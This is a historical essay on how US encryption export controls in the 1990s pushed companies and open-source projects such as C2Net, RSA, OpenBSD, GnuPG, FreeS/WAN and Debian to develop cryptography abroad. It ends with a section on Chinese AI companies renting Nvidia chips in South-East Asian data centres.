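Programs written in Java, Sun Microsystems' programming language, could request encryption through a standard interface. Sun put the ciphers and the part of the interface used to call them in a separate package, the Java Cryptography Extension, which it at first distributed only in the United States and Canada. Foreign developers therefore had to write their own versions of both, which they could do from Sun's published documentation. IAIK, an institute at Graz University of Technology in Austria, produced one such package, and programs written for Sun's package could use it instead.

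Java also let foreign suppliers add encryption to an American browser without changing the browser itself. Brokat, a German company, provided banks with Java programs that ran in the customer's browser and encrypted the connection themselves. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) quotes a committee that advised the US Commerce Department, which found that Brokat entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than the export versions of American browsers did. By 1998 Brokat had half of the European market. An industry group that opposed the controls paid for part of the paper's research, but the finding about Brokat came from the committee.

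Microsoft offered the government a different solution with CryptoAPI, which it introduced in Windows in 1996. When an application needed to encrypt data, Windows passed the request to a separate module. Windows loaded only modules with Microsoft's digital signature, and Microsoft would not sign a strong one until its maker had complied with the US export rules. A foreign company could write a module from the published documentation, but an ordinary copy of Windows would not run it without that signature.

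The EAR later made a similar distinction, defining an "open cryptographic interface" as one designed to let customers or others insert encryption without the manufacturer's help. An interface that required modules to be signed was not open in this sense. Sun also required signed modules when it began to export its own encryption package.

Signatures made the control on interfaces much stronger, though users could still get around it. In September 1999 Andrew Fernandes, a security consultant in Canada, pointed out that Windows accepted modules signed with either of two keys. A user could replace the second key and load an unapproved module, and Microsoft's own modules would keep working. But few companies would have wanted to sell a product that required customers to tamper with Windows.

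These measures did little when the source code was public. Anyone abroad could add the missing calls or delete a signature check, then compile and distribute the result. Young had added missing calls with a 16-kilobyte patch in 1990, and Laurie did the same repeatedly for Apache. Removing the hooks made their work more tedious, but a competent programmer could replace them.

The control had more effect on what people received by default. For almost two years, anyone who downloaded Mozilla from the official site got a browser without encryption. Kerberos users abroad waited longer for a modern version. In September 1997 a contributor to a NetBSD mailing list reported that a foreign team was still working on Kerberos 5 and had not released it, more than three years after Gilmore had offered to help organise one. A month later an Australian asked MIT's developers where to get Kerberos, and Theodore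 Ts'o directed him to eBones, which still used the older version 4.

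## American companies that developed encryption abroad

The programmers who put encryption back into Kerberos and Apache had no American employer. But an American company that wanted to sell strong encryption overseas could pay foreigners to write the software outside the United States, sell it from there, and run the rest of its business from home.

Three Californian companies tried developing encryption abroad between 1996 and 1999. C2Net went ahead without consulting the government and would not say where its programmers were. Sun Microsystems announced its plan before talking to officials. RSA Data Security negotiated with the Commerce Department for months before announcing anything.

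### Conditions for working abroad

All three companies relied on the same reading of the rules. Greg Broiles summarized it on a cryptography mailing list in January 1999, writing that US law did not prohibit development abroad as long as US persons took no part in it and supplied no technical assistance or data.

The programmers therefore had to be foreigners working outside the United States. Even visiting the head office would have made them US persons for the length of the visit.

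The code also had to be foreign, though American designs were less of a problem if they were public. Sameer Parekh, C2Net's president, said that his company's web server followed protocols published by Netscape and internet standards bodies, and that most work on new standards happened in the United States.

The ban on technical assistance made even testing legally sensitive. In *Interview with Sameer Parekh*, Parekh told Dennis that his American staff did only a little quality assurance because it was "too close to the export issue". Reporting a crash was probably harmless, but explaining how to fix a program's encryption was the kind of help the rule was meant to stop.

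These conditions restricted technical work but not business activities. Americans could own the foreign operation, take its profits, put their brand on the product and advertise it.

### C2Net

Parekh started C2Net as an internet access and privacy service while a student at Berkeley. He put together the first version of its web server, later called Stronghold, in the United States, so he could not simply send that version abroad.

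In September 1996 UK Web, a company in Leeds, began selling an international edition of Stronghold everywhere except the United States and Canada. It cost £329, used 128-bit encryption and came with its source code. According to the announcement, which Parekh (1996) posted as *C2NET AND UK WEB OFFER UNCRIPPLED SECURITY SOFTWARE TO WEB USERS*, this was possible because Stronghold "was written using software developed outside the US". The announcement credits Ben Laurie and Eric Young but does not specify how much of Parekh's own work was in the international edition. Two months later Parekh told the cypherpunks' mailing list that all of C2Net's development took place outside the United States.

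The company also offered SafePassage, a program that ran on the user's computer, between an export-grade browser and the internet. The browser connected to SafePassage with 40-bit encryption, and SafePassage connected to websites at full strength. For customers who wanted faster encryption, C2Net added support for a hardware accelerator from nCipher, which C2Net (1997) emphasized was also made outside the United States.

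When Dennis interviewed him in 1997, Parekh had nine employees in the United States, two abroad, and a couple of contractors. The US employees handled marketing, sales and documentation. If all the development really happened overseas, about four people did it, building on Apache and SSLeay, and they supported almost 20 kinds of Unix. A survey had found Stronghold serving some 20,000 internet domains, though Parekh warned that one machine could host many of them.

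Parekh refused to say which country the programmers were in. The Clinton administration had appointed an envoy, David Aaron, to persuade other governments to adopt similar controls, and Parekh did not want Aaron to know which government to approach. The secrecy also kept outsiders from checking whether the work was as foreign as he claimed.

Parekh said that no official had contacted him. He had heard rumours that the NSA visited other companies and warned them that selling encryption would damage the rest of their business. C2Net had no other business, and Parekh suggested that larger companies license his software and let him take the risk.

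### Sun and Elvis+

Sun, one of those larger companies, announced in May 1997 that it would sell encryption software from Elvis+, a company that scientists from the Soviet space programme had founded near Moscow. Sun would ship the software to foreign customers from distributors outside the United States, starting in August, according to a Wall Street Journal report posted by Chudov (1997) as *Sun Sells Encryption Software Overseas, Skirting U.S. Policy*. The product, SunScreen SKIP E+, protected internet traffic with triple DES and 128-bit ciphers. It cost $99 or $149, depending on the version of Windows.

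The Russians had based it on SKIP, a protocol Sun had developed and published. Sun owned 10 per cent of Elvis+ but said it had given the company no technical assistance. Jim Bidzos, RSA's president, told the Journal that if the government didn't stop Sun, Sun's competitors would probably do the same.

Within days, the White House said it was reviewing the arrangement, according to a report forwarded in *News about Sun and Elvis* (Metzger, 1997). By July the NSA had asked for the product's source code, but the president of Elvis+, Alexander Galitsky, refused to hand over all of it. A Californian firm that represented Elvis+ offered two to four modules under a confidentiality agreement so that the NSA could compare them with Sun's code, according to a Computer Reseller News article forwarded in *FYI* (Hettinga, 1997). The comparison could have revealed copying, but not whether Sun's engineers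 had explained to the Russians how to write the program.

*Sun's Delivery Of Russian Crypto Is Delayed*, a commentary by the Washington law firm Steptoe, called the strategy "not patently illegal" but risky. The government could argue that Sun had exported controlled technical data when it published the protocol two years earlier. The firm doubted that this argument would survive a constitutional challenge, but Sun might have had to go to court to settle the question.

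No product appeared in August. In March 1998 the Wall Street Journal reported, in an article that EKR (1998) posted as *Sun to hold Elvis+ export*, that the plan had stalled after nine months of government inquiry. John McFarlane, a Sun vice president, said there were signs that the Commerce Department had found nothing irregular. Sun's lawyers had advised that it could sell the software without permission, but McFarlane said the company had held back because it was a major supplier to the US government and wanted to be a "good citizen".

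The department does not appear to have published a finding, so it remains unclear whether Sun gave technical help. McFarlane's account suggests that the open inquiry alone was enough to keep the product off the market, because Sun had other business with the government to protect.

Humphrey Polanen, the Sun manager in charge of the project, had resigned by then to start a company in Europe with Galitsky and much of the Elvis+ development team. In *International Cryptography*, Schneier (1999) later described Elvis+ as part of TrustWorks, which he called an American company.

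### RSA in Brisbane

RSA had already tried to get strong encryption from abroad. In 1996 it announced that it would pay for Chinese government scientists to develop some, but Bidzos told the Journal the next year that this had stalled. RSA was also sending its Japanese subsidiary products that it could legally export, which the subsidiary bundled with Japanese encryption software. Computerwoche reports that RSA created a subsidiary called Nihon-RSA in late 1997, but that date must be too late if this is the subsidiary Bidzos described in May of that year.

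In January 1999 RSA announced a subsidiary in Brisbane, with Young as chief technical officer and Tim Hudson as technical director of development. Its first product was BSAFE SSL-C, a toolkit based on SSLeay that let other companies add encryption to their software. According to American Banker, the toolkit could contain no American technology and no US employees could work on it. RSA could therefore sell it abroad with keys of any length and without a special US licence.

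The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998), in force from 31 December, had just made it easier to export encryption from the United States to insurers, health organisations, online merchants and subsidiaries of American companies, among others. Because these concessions depended on who the customer was, they were less useful to RSA, whose customers would build the toolkit into products for all kinds of users.

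Bidzos played down the export controls as a reason for the move and said RSA had chosen Australia for its cryptographic expertise. But in Tech Monitor's view, RSA could compete with foreign companies such as Ireland's Baltimore Technologies only by moving production offshore.

Several programmers on the cryptography mailing list wondered how RSA could call the toolkit foreign when Americans had invented most of the ciphers in it, including RSA's own RC4. McLellan, who heard the story second-hand, says Young and Hudson spent months persuading examiners from the Commerce Department and the NSA that their code did not derive from American code or technical analysis. Young had to discard and rewrite any module whose foreign origin he could not document.

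RC2 and RC4 were the hardest cases. Both had appeared anonymously on the internet, and nobody could prove where those versions had come from. Young rewrote both from public documents, using published conference proceedings for RC4. RSA's engineers then brought in the company's original RC4 code to show that Young's version was written differently. Other Australian cryptographers confirmed in writing that a programmer could produce RC4 from public information. McLellan says officials of both countries eventually certified the toolkit as entirely Australian.

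The examiners appear to have accepted that a foreigner could independently write code for an American algorithm, but they wanted a documented foreign source for each piece of code. Even Young's earlier work did not automatically qualify, although RSA had bought his DES code years before for its American toolkit.

### What the move cost RSA

Two programmers and three lawyers are known to have worked on RSA's move offshore. WilmerHale's *RSA Data Security Adopts New Encryption Export Strategy* names the lawyers, who worked with the Commerce Department to set up the subsidiary. RSA engineers also helped with the RC4 comparison, and the Brisbane office presumably had other staff. RSA does not seem to have published a headcount or a budget.

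If Young and Hudson had each spent a full year on the rewriting and the evidence, the total would have been two years of skilled work. They needed ordinary computers for this work.

RSA could build on SSLeay, which had been in use for more than three years and which other programmers had tested in their own products. Much of RSA's money went toward proof of where the code came from. A company without two experienced foreign authors and a working library would have had to spend far more on the software itself.

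RSA kept its headquarters and brand in California. McLellan thought the brand was worth a great deal, and wrote that in Japan and elsewhere in Asia, RSA could charge extra for a DES module simply because it carried the company's name. Brisbane also had a sales role, so some of the commercial work moved there along with the programming.

### Whether ownership brought US law with it

Rich Salz, formerly of the Open Software Foundation, was surprised that RSA could do this through a subsidiary. In November 1997 he had told the same mailing list that, according to an official legal opinion, US encryption rules applied to any company wholly owned by Americans. When RSA announced its plans, he added that the foundation had got this advice from Hale and Dorr (now WilmerHale), the law firm that helped RSA set up in Brisbane.

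Broiles replied that the Commerce Department had accepted what C2Net and Sun had been doing all along. He thought it hardly remarkable that American rules did not cover foreigners working abroad on foreign software.

Salz did not give the firm's reasoning, so it is hard to say whether its lawyers changed their minds. The definition of a US person left out subsidiaries incorporated abroad, which supports Broiles's view. The earlier advice was still sensible for a subsidiary that expected to share engineers and code with its parent. The Commerce Department told the Wall Street Journal that RSA's arrangement was legal because no American technology or personnel would be involved in making the product.

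### Australian law and the Wassenaar change

A company that satisfied the US government also had to satisfy the government of the country where it developed its encryption. Stewart Baker, a Washington lawyer and former general counsel of the NSA, pointed out that Australia had export controls too and usually sided with the United States. He compared RSA's move there to leaving Minneapolis for Chicago because of the cold: "quite possibly an improvement but not exactly a solution".

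McLellan agreed that Australia was a close ally with strict rules on paper. But successive governments had failed to extend those rules from disks to the internet, and anyone could download the international version of PGP from a public server, even one at the Australian Defence Force Academy. RSA didn't have to rely on this gap. After long negotiations, Australia had given it a licence to ship BSAFE SSL-C to developers anywhere except a few "pariah" countries, with only routine reporting. The licence answered Baker's objection for RSA, but another company would have needed its own, and a later government might have been less generous.

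The United States was meanwhile trying to remove the advantage of moving development abroad. On 3 December 1998, the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of arms and goods with military uses, agreed in Vienna to control mass-market encryption software for the first time. Aaron, the envoy Parekh had been worried about, announced the decision, according to Pressman's Reuters report *U.S. gets its way on crypto controls*. The new controls covered mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits and most other products with keys longer than 56 bits. *Wassenaar Arrangement 1998*, a summary by the campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia (EFA), notes that public-domain software remained exempt.

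The change therefore mattered more to companies than to volunteers who gave their code away. A commercial product with 128-bit keys might now need a licence from the country where it was written, even if no American had helped write it. The United States could not easily apply its law to such a product, but it could encourage that country's government to control it.

How well this worked depended on the host country. The agreement was not a treaty, and each member wrote its own rules. McLellan did not expect it to affect RSA's Australian licence, which predated the meeting. He also cited semi-official comments from Canada, Finland and Ireland that suggested they would change little. He argued that a licence hardly hinders a sale if it arrives quickly and predictably.

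The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees technical standards for the internet, was more worried. In a statement forwarded by Hettinga (1998) as *Harmful changes to Wassenaar Arrangement*, it warned that the restrictions would especially harm smaller countries, where the local market or expertise might be inadequate.

Bidzos said the agreement would have no effect unless countries applied it uniformly, and they never did. Diffie and Landau (2005) recount in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that European governments became less willing to cooperate after reports that the United States might be using a surveillance network called Echelon for commercial spying. In June 2000 the European Union announced the end of controls on encryption exports among its members and close trading partners. The next month the United States stopped requiring licences for encryption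 exports to the EU and nine other countries, including Australia and Japan, where RSA had its subsidiaries.

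## Projects based outside the United States, and how much work moved

Free-software projects had no American parent company, but most had American volunteers. A single patch from one of them could make it unclear whether US law covered the whole program. Some projects refused patches from Americans. Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, accepted them and kept the resulting software on a server in Europe.

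### OpenBSD and GnuPG

OpenBSD, a free operating system, was based in Calgary, Canada. In October 1996 somebody on a mailing list asked whether the project had exported its encryption software from the United States. Theo de Raadt, OpenBSD's founder, replied that the software was not written there, and that he had made phone calls about Canadian law before starting. He regarded the ITAR as "just some US law", but he sometimes travelled through the United States and did not want to take any risks.

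According to OpenBSD's page on cryptography, Canada put no significant restriction on exports of encryption software and was even more explicit about freely available software. The project took encryption code only from countries with usable export rules, and it appealed for "non-American" cryptographers. *Cryptography in OpenBSD* (Keromytis and colleagues, 1999) described the policy by location rather than nationality, saying that everyone who worked on cryptography did so outside countries with restrictive laws. The difference mattered under US law because the ban on technical assistance also applied to Americans abroad.

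The policy did OpenBSD little visible harm, though nobody can know how many American patches it missed. Because the whole operating system came from Canada, its developers could put encryption anywhere in it. OpenBSD included IPsec, a standard for encrypting internet traffic packet by packet, from 1997, and the project says it was the first operating system to do so. In late 1999 it added OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers securely, which its developers built from an older, freely licensed version of ssh.

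GnuPG began in September 1997, when Richard Stallman, the American founder of the GNU free-software project, asked programmers at a meeting in Aachen to write a free replacement for PGP. US export law prevented GNU from writing one in the United States or having US citizens write it abroad. Werner Koch, a German programmer who wanted a new project, released a first version that December. Koch (2007) recounts in *GnuPG's 10th birthday* that GNU had wanted such a program for years but had to wait for the basic US patents on public-key encryption to expire, which they did in April and August 1997.

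Americans could not distribute GnuPG. When a user asked about offering it from an American server, Koch (1998), in *US Restrictions for gnupg*, said no and implied that the user could be jailed for it. Contributing code was also awkward, because the Free Software Foundation, GNU's parent organisation, wanted a signed transfer of copyright for any substantial piece of code. Moore (1998), in *Code contributions*, pointed out that an American who signed would be confessing to an illegal export, which made it "rather difficult to do much in the US except compile".

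Peter Gutmann offered his random-number code the day after the first release, and other volunteers supplied ciphers. Version 1.0 followed in September 1999. That year the German economics ministry paid for a Windows version, and according to Koch, the US government tried to persuade Germany to abandon its liberal encryption policy.

### FreeS/WAN after the controls eased

John Gilmore, who had earlier offered to organise a foreign version of Kerberos, started FreeS/WAN to bring IPsec to Linux. He hoped computers would eventually encrypt traffic between them automatically, even if their owners had not arranged it beforehand. The project called this opportunistic encryption. Gilmore, an American, left the programming to people in Canada and Greece.

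FreeS/WAN's *Cryptography Export Restrictions* says the project could not accept code from US citizens or residents, "not even small bug fixes". Americans could report bugs and join discussions on the public mailing list, which the project considered protected speech. It discouraged private letters to its developers in case officials treated them as technical assistance. *FreeSWAN & US export controls*, a mailing-list post from December 2001, credits Americans with important help in testing and design, so the rule mainly excluded their code.

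Alexander Kjeldaas, a Norwegian, applied the same rule to the encryption patches he maintained for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In November 1998 he turned down an American's changes but offered to rewrite them from a description, which the American thought would be unproductive. Kjeldaas said he was following FreeS/WAN and did not know whether accepting illegally exported code could make him liable when he visited the United States. Working from an American's description might not have been safer than accepting the code, because of the ban on technical assistance.

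In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) let anyone export freely available encryption source code after notifying the bureau. FreeS/WAN kept its rule against American code. Henry Spencer, one of its developers, argued that August that an official could easily reverse the change. He cited satellite technology, where reasonable rules had become strict within four years. He also argued that once the program contained American code, it would be extremely difficult to prove that all of it had been removed. Gilmore added in December 2001 that no court had set a binding precedent, so the government remained free to restore the controls.

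By then, FreeS/WAN's refusal to accept American changes was an obstacle to including it in the standard Linux kernel. David Miller, the American who maintained the kernel's networking code, complained in May 2002 that FreeS/WAN would not let him edit its files, so he could not do his job if they became part of the kernel. On the kernel mailing list that February, one programmer had argued that FreeS/WAN rejected American changes only to its own copy, and that kernel developers could alter theirs as they liked. Another replied that the two copies would diverge until FreeS/WAN's updates no longer fitted the kernel's.

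Miller and Alexey Kuznetsov wrote a replacement, which *Linux-2.5 IPsec* introduces as "yet another IPsec". Slashdot's *Crypto and IPSec Merged into 2.5* reported its arrival in October 2002 as the first serious cryptography in the mainstream kernel. For almost three years after the rules changed, users had to patch their kernels by hand to get IPsec, even though Linux could have had it built in. An anonymous critic told Gilmore in 2001 that without FreeS/WAN the kernel would already have contained something more mature. The claim is hard to test, but the replacement followed soon after Miller's complaint, which gives it some support.

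FreeS/WAN's other troubles had little to do with nationality. The project also declined a patch from a professor in Switzerland that added support for the certificates Windows used to identify computers, and one from a French company that made IPsec work behind shared internet connections. Packt's *the history of openswan* calls the standard release without these patches "next to useless" for most real-world private networks. Paul Wouters and Ken Bantoft, who wrote it, had a stake in that judgment because both worked on rival versions. Openswan, which Wouters's group released in November 2003, included both features.

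FreeS/WAN announced its end in March 2004, according to IEEE's *Items from security-related news* (2004). In the project's closing letter, Claudia Schmeing wrote that opportunistic encryption had not caught on and that the funders had withdrawn. She did not blame the project's refusal to accept American code, and still defended it.

The refusal was meant to protect FreeS/WAN if the United States restored its controls on free source code, which has not happened. Spencer's reasoning was sensible given what he knew, because the project could drop the rule at any time but could not easily reinstate it. The rule hurt FreeS/WAN more than a similar rule would have hurt GnuPG, a separate program that no American had to maintain.

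### Debian's non-US archive

Debian kept its main archive on a server in the United States. By July 1997 it had a second archive for encryption software, first in Dresden and later in the Netherlands, according to Debian Wiki's *The non-US archive*. Americans could legally download from the second archive.

The archive kept programs off Debian's American server but did not exclude American programmers, so much of the work could stay in the United States. Sam Hartman, a Debian developer, wrote in a 2001 white paper that the project did nothing to prevent Americans from uploading to the foreign server, or to help them follow the rules when they did. Hartman maintained two programs of American origin there, one of them Kerberos 5. *Exploring Cryptographic Software in Debian's Main Archive* (Thomsen, 2001), a lawyer's reply to the white paper, warned that US law covered anyone in the country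 who posted software to a site abroad. Before January 2000, such an upload would normally have needed a licence.

Keeping two archives was inconvenient for Debian's users, for CD makers and for the operators of mirror sites. Developers also could not simply build encryption into a program in the main archive. The mail server Postfix, for example, came as two packages, one with encryption and one without.

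### The 1999 survey

These projects don't show how much encryption work was done outside the United States. The best count from the time is the George Washington University survey of June 1999, by Hoffman and colleagues. They updated a database that Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had kept from 1993 to 1997. They posted a call for information on specialist mailing lists and went through trade magazines and buyers' guides, but found most of the new products by searching the web.

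| | December 1997 | May 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign products | 656 | 805 |
| Countries making them | 29 | 35 |
| Foreign makers and distributors | 474 | 512 |
| Products from the United Kingdom | 119 | 139 |
| Products from Germany | 76 | 104 |
| Products from Japan | 6 | 18 |
| Products from Mexico | 1 | 6 |

At least 167 of the 805 products, about one in five, used a cipher that the survey classed as strong: Triple DES, IDEA, Blowfish, RC5 or CAST-128. This is a minimum because the list left out RC4, which many web products used with 128-bit keys.

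Hoffman and colleagues concluded that foreign and American products were comparable in quality on average, with good and bad ones in both groups. They based this on products that NAI Labs, the research division of Network Associates, had bought or downloaded over the years, and reported no test scores. Two of the five authors worked at NAI Labs, Network Associates wanted to sell PGP abroad, and opponents of the controls had paid for part of the research. The Commerce Department and the NSA, which had the opposite interest, warned in a 1996 study that some foreign products were weaker than labeled.

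The growth figures should also be read with care. Mexico's count rose because the survey found five products made by one company. That company was founded in 1996, so some of the products may already have existed when the earlier count ended. The survey counted products and companies but not sales, users or programmers, so a little-used disk encryptor counted the same as a leading firewall. The researchers acknowledged that they had little time and limited resources, and they did not update the American list, which stood at 963 products in December 1997.

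### Relocated, protected or independent

A foreign product in the survey is an example of offshore relocation only if it came from American work that moved abroad. It might instead have come from a foreign company that grew because the controls weakened its American competitors, or it might have appeared whatever the United States did.

Relocation probably accounts for a small share of the survey's total. The known cases, from the international releases of PGP to FreeS/WAN and RSA's toolkit in Australia, come to about a dozen programs, which would have made up 1.5 per cent if the survey had listed them all. There may be more cases, since some companies hid what they were doing, as C2Net did, but even ten times as many would be 15 per cent. A count of products understates their importance, since other developers built on programs such as SSLeay.

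There is good evidence from individual cases that the controls protected some foreign companies. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a product that routed web traffic from 40-bit export browsers through its own 128-bit software. Few people would have needed it if American companies could have exported strong browsers. The same limits on American exports helped Brokat get into internet banking, though it later expanded until encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue. Foreign companies also claimed in their advertising that American products came with red tape and weak encryption.

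A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that customers sometimes chose foreign products over American ones that seemed weaker. That admission carries weight because both agencies were administering the controls. The study also found that American software still dominated world markets.

Other foreign work clearly did not depend on the controls. Sophos, a British company, moved into data security in 1985, before the web existed. Check Point, an Israeli maker of firewalls, earned 45 per cent of its revenue in the United States, where customers could buy American encryption of any strength. That figure covers all its products, so it shows only that the company could compete where the controls did not shield it from American rivals.

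Research gives a cleaner test, because export controls gave foreign entrants no advantage in the US government's contest for a cipher to replace DES. Schneier noted in 1999 that ten of the 15 submissions came from outside the country, and a Belgian design won in 2000. Schneier opposed the controls and had entered a cipher of his own, but anyone could check the number of entries. The count measures expertise, however, and a country can have excellent cryptographers without an encryption industry.

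To tell which of the 805 products came from relocated work and which the controls had protected from American competition, a researcher would need to know when each company started, where its programmers had worked before, and how its sales compared in markets where American rivals could and could not offer strong encryption. The survey recorded algorithms, platforms and distribution methods instead. The evidence is therefore good enough to call relocation a small part of the total, but not to say how many of the other products the controls had protected. Hoffman and colleagues suggested that later research combine their data with economic measures.

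### What returned after January 2000

People involved in the dispute disagreed about why the United States relaxed its export controls. Koch credited Germany's refusal to regulate encryption. Schmeing pointed to *Bernstein*, a lawsuit against the controls. Peter Swire and Ahmad attributed the change to the administration's acceptance that the internet needed strong encryption. Swire was best placed to know, since he chaired the White House working group that prepared the decision, but he was also describing his own side's reasons.

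American programmers returned to some projects fairly quickly. OpenSSL had decided by October 2000 that it could accept their code, according to a second-hand report from Paul Smith on a Debian mailing list. David Shaw, an American, joined GnuPG in 2001 (by Koch's account) or 2002 (according to GnuPG's website) and became one of its main developers. NetBSD had kept a separate domestic edition for Americans. Once it had worked out the new rules, it could export that code too, according to NetBSD's *crypto export*.

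Debian took longer. The January 2000 rule was unclear about compiled programs, which the government addressed in an amendment that October. The project then obtained legal advice and rewrote its archive software to hide each new encryption program until the government had been notified. The software e-mailed BXA automatically, but the NSA wanted its copy on paper, so volunteers mailed those notices weekly. *Cryptographic software in main archive* (Towns, March 2002) announced the first programs to move: OpenSSL, OpenSSH and GnuPG, all of them led by developers abroad.

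Moving packages from Debian's non-US archive to an American server brought them under American export rules again. Debian's *WARNING* (2002) suggested that mirror sites in the United States consider blocking downloads from eight embargoed countries. The non-US archive shrank to 29 packages by May 2005, and Debian dropped it with the release that June. Even then, five packages could not move to the main archive.

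OpenBSD stayed in Canada, and Koch's project, GnuPG, kept its servers in Europe. In *The return of the crypto wars ?*, Koch (2014) thought that keeping them there looked wise after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) penalised an unlicensed export of encryption software. According to a law firm's note he quoted, this was probably the first such penalty that did not also involve a fully sanctioned country. GnuPG had little reason to move its servers, since American volunteers could now contribute from home.

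In February 2016 Schneier, Kathleen Seidel and Saranya Vijayakumar published *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*. They counted 865 products from 55 countries, of which 546, or 63 per cent, came from outside the United States. The foreign share had been 41 per cent in December 1997. Germany had the most products after the United States, with 112.

The two surveys used different methods, so the increase may not be real, and the foreign total was lower than in 1999. But foreign development had outlasted the controls by 16 years, which suggests that much of it no longer needed their protection, if it ever had. The comparison cannot show how those companies would have fared without the controls in the 1990s. By 2016 foreign customers had another reason to avoid American products, because Edward Snowden had revealed the extent of NSA surveillance in 2013.

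## Chinese AI training in South-East Asian data centres

Chinese AI companies are the buyers that US export controls are meant to block, unlike the American encryption companies of the 1990s, which were the sellers. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Most of these chips come from the American company Nvidia. Many Chinese companies now rent Nvidia chips abroad, mainly in South-East Asia, train models on them and take the models back to China.

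Chinese AI training in South-East Asian data centres appears to be the largest documented case of AI work moving abroad because of a restriction. Estimates for late 2026 put the rented computing power at the equivalent of 1 million to 1.2 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit of comparison.

Chinese AI companies go abroad to get chips, whereas C2Net and RSA did so to reach customers. Once an encryption program had been written abroad, its owner could keep selling it, but an AI laboratory that rents chips has them only until the lease ends and needs more for its next model.

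### The hard drives taken to Malaysia

The most detailed account of such a move is a Wall Street Journal report from June 2025, which Mint reprinted. In early March 2025, four engineers from a company the report does not name flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with a suitcase holding 15 hard drives. The drives contained spreadsheets, images and video clips for training a model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, so the total would be about 2,400 chips.

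Later reports differ on how much data the engineers carried. The original wording is "The drives contained 80 terabytes", which most naturally means all 60 drives together, or about 1.3 terabytes each. No hard drive then on sale could hold 80 terabytes. Each suitcase could have held that much, but the sentence does not suggest it.

The company flew the data out because sending it over the internet could have taken months. That implies a slow connection, because 80 terabytes would take about a week to send at one gigabit per second and two and a half months at 100 megabits per second.

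Before the flight, engineers in China spent more than eight weeks optimising the data and adjusting the training program, because major changes would be hard to make once the data had left the country. The travellers later took home several hundred gigabytes of data, including the model's weights. A one-gigabit connection could have transferred that much in an hour or two.

The company had used the same data centre in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia and its vendors then began checking more strictly who was using the chips. Late that year the data centre asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity instead, which both sides thought might attract less scrutiny. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. The engineers had packed all the drives in one piece of luggage in 2024,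 but in 2025 they divided them among four suitcases to avoid raising suspicion at customs.

Asia Times later summarised the Journal as saying that none of this appeared to violate any law. According to the more cautious text in Mint, several intermediaries usually stand between Nvidia and a Chinese user, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether anyone is breaking US rules or guidance. The company's precautions do not show whether anyone broke the law, because it could lose the servers if an audit identified it, even if nobody had.

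The Journal described a similar case in November 2025. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train systems for finance and science. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes that number as enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too small to train a new one. By that measure, the 300 servers in Malaysia were also far too few to train one. But Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* points out that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek have trained powerful models with a fraction of the computing power their American rivals used.

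### Why leasing was legal

Much larger companies were also training abroad. By November 2025, Alibaba, the e-commerce group behind the Qwen models, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes the Doubao models, were training their latest models in South-East Asia. The Financial Times reported this, citing two people with direct knowledge, in an article The Irish Times reprinted as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*. Neither company commented. The two people said offshore training had grown steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration moved to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

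The Chinese companies typically leased data centres that non-Chinese firms owned and operated. US export controls applied to the shipment of chips, and these chips went to owners who could lawfully receive them. The Chinese tenants used the chips over a network, which US law did not treat as an export. BIS could have attached conditions to its chip export licences to prevent such rentals, but Tan writes that it had not historically done so. Chinese companies could even rent chips inside the United States.

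In its last days, the Biden administration tried to close this gap with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many chips each country could buy. Thea Kendler, who had run export controls at the Commerce Department, told the Journal that foreign buyers would have had to accept conditions on how they used the chips, possibly including a ban on Chinese customers. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before it took effect, and instead issued guidance warning American companies to take steps to stop customers from using their chips to train Chinese models.

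Strictly speaking, leasing was already lawful and remained so after the rule was withdrawn, though the Financial Times gave the withdrawal as the reason it was lawful.

Owning the chips was harder. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million of Nvidia's more recent H200 chips in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without a decision, according to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

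The Financial Times' sources named DeepSeek as an exception. It trained its models in China, where it had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the US bans took effect. It was also working with Huawei to develop Chinese replacements, and Huawei had stationed engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters in Hangzhou.

A year later, DeepSeek may no longer have relied on its old stock. According to Business Standard, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had found that DeepSeek and three other Chinese developers had made their latest models with Blackwell chips. The United States had never allowed Nvidia to sell those chips to China, so DeepSeek could not have stockpiled them legally before a ban. If DePue is right, DeepSeek either rented them abroad or used smuggled ones. It plans to train its next major model in 2027, mainly on Huawei chips.

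### Why South-East Asia

Chinese companies could also legally rent in the United States, so they must have had other reasons to prefer South-East Asia. Tan thinks they most likely wanted to avoid American surveillance. US law allows the government to collect intelligence on foreigners from American cloud providers, and American officials can investigate more easily on US soil. He acknowledges that little is known about how much Chinese companies rent there.

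The property company Jones Lang LaSalle estimated that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia had nearly 2,000 megawatts of data-centre capacity by mid-2025, about as much as London and Frankfurt combined. In March and April 2025, Malaysia imported $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan, more than in the whole of 2024.

Some investors bought servers planning to rent them to Chinese customers. Adam Ooi, a director of a Malaysian family office, put $5 million into a fund that bought hundreds of Nvidia servers after finding customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia. He told the Journal that the fund's managers had urged him to move fast "before the rules tighten up".

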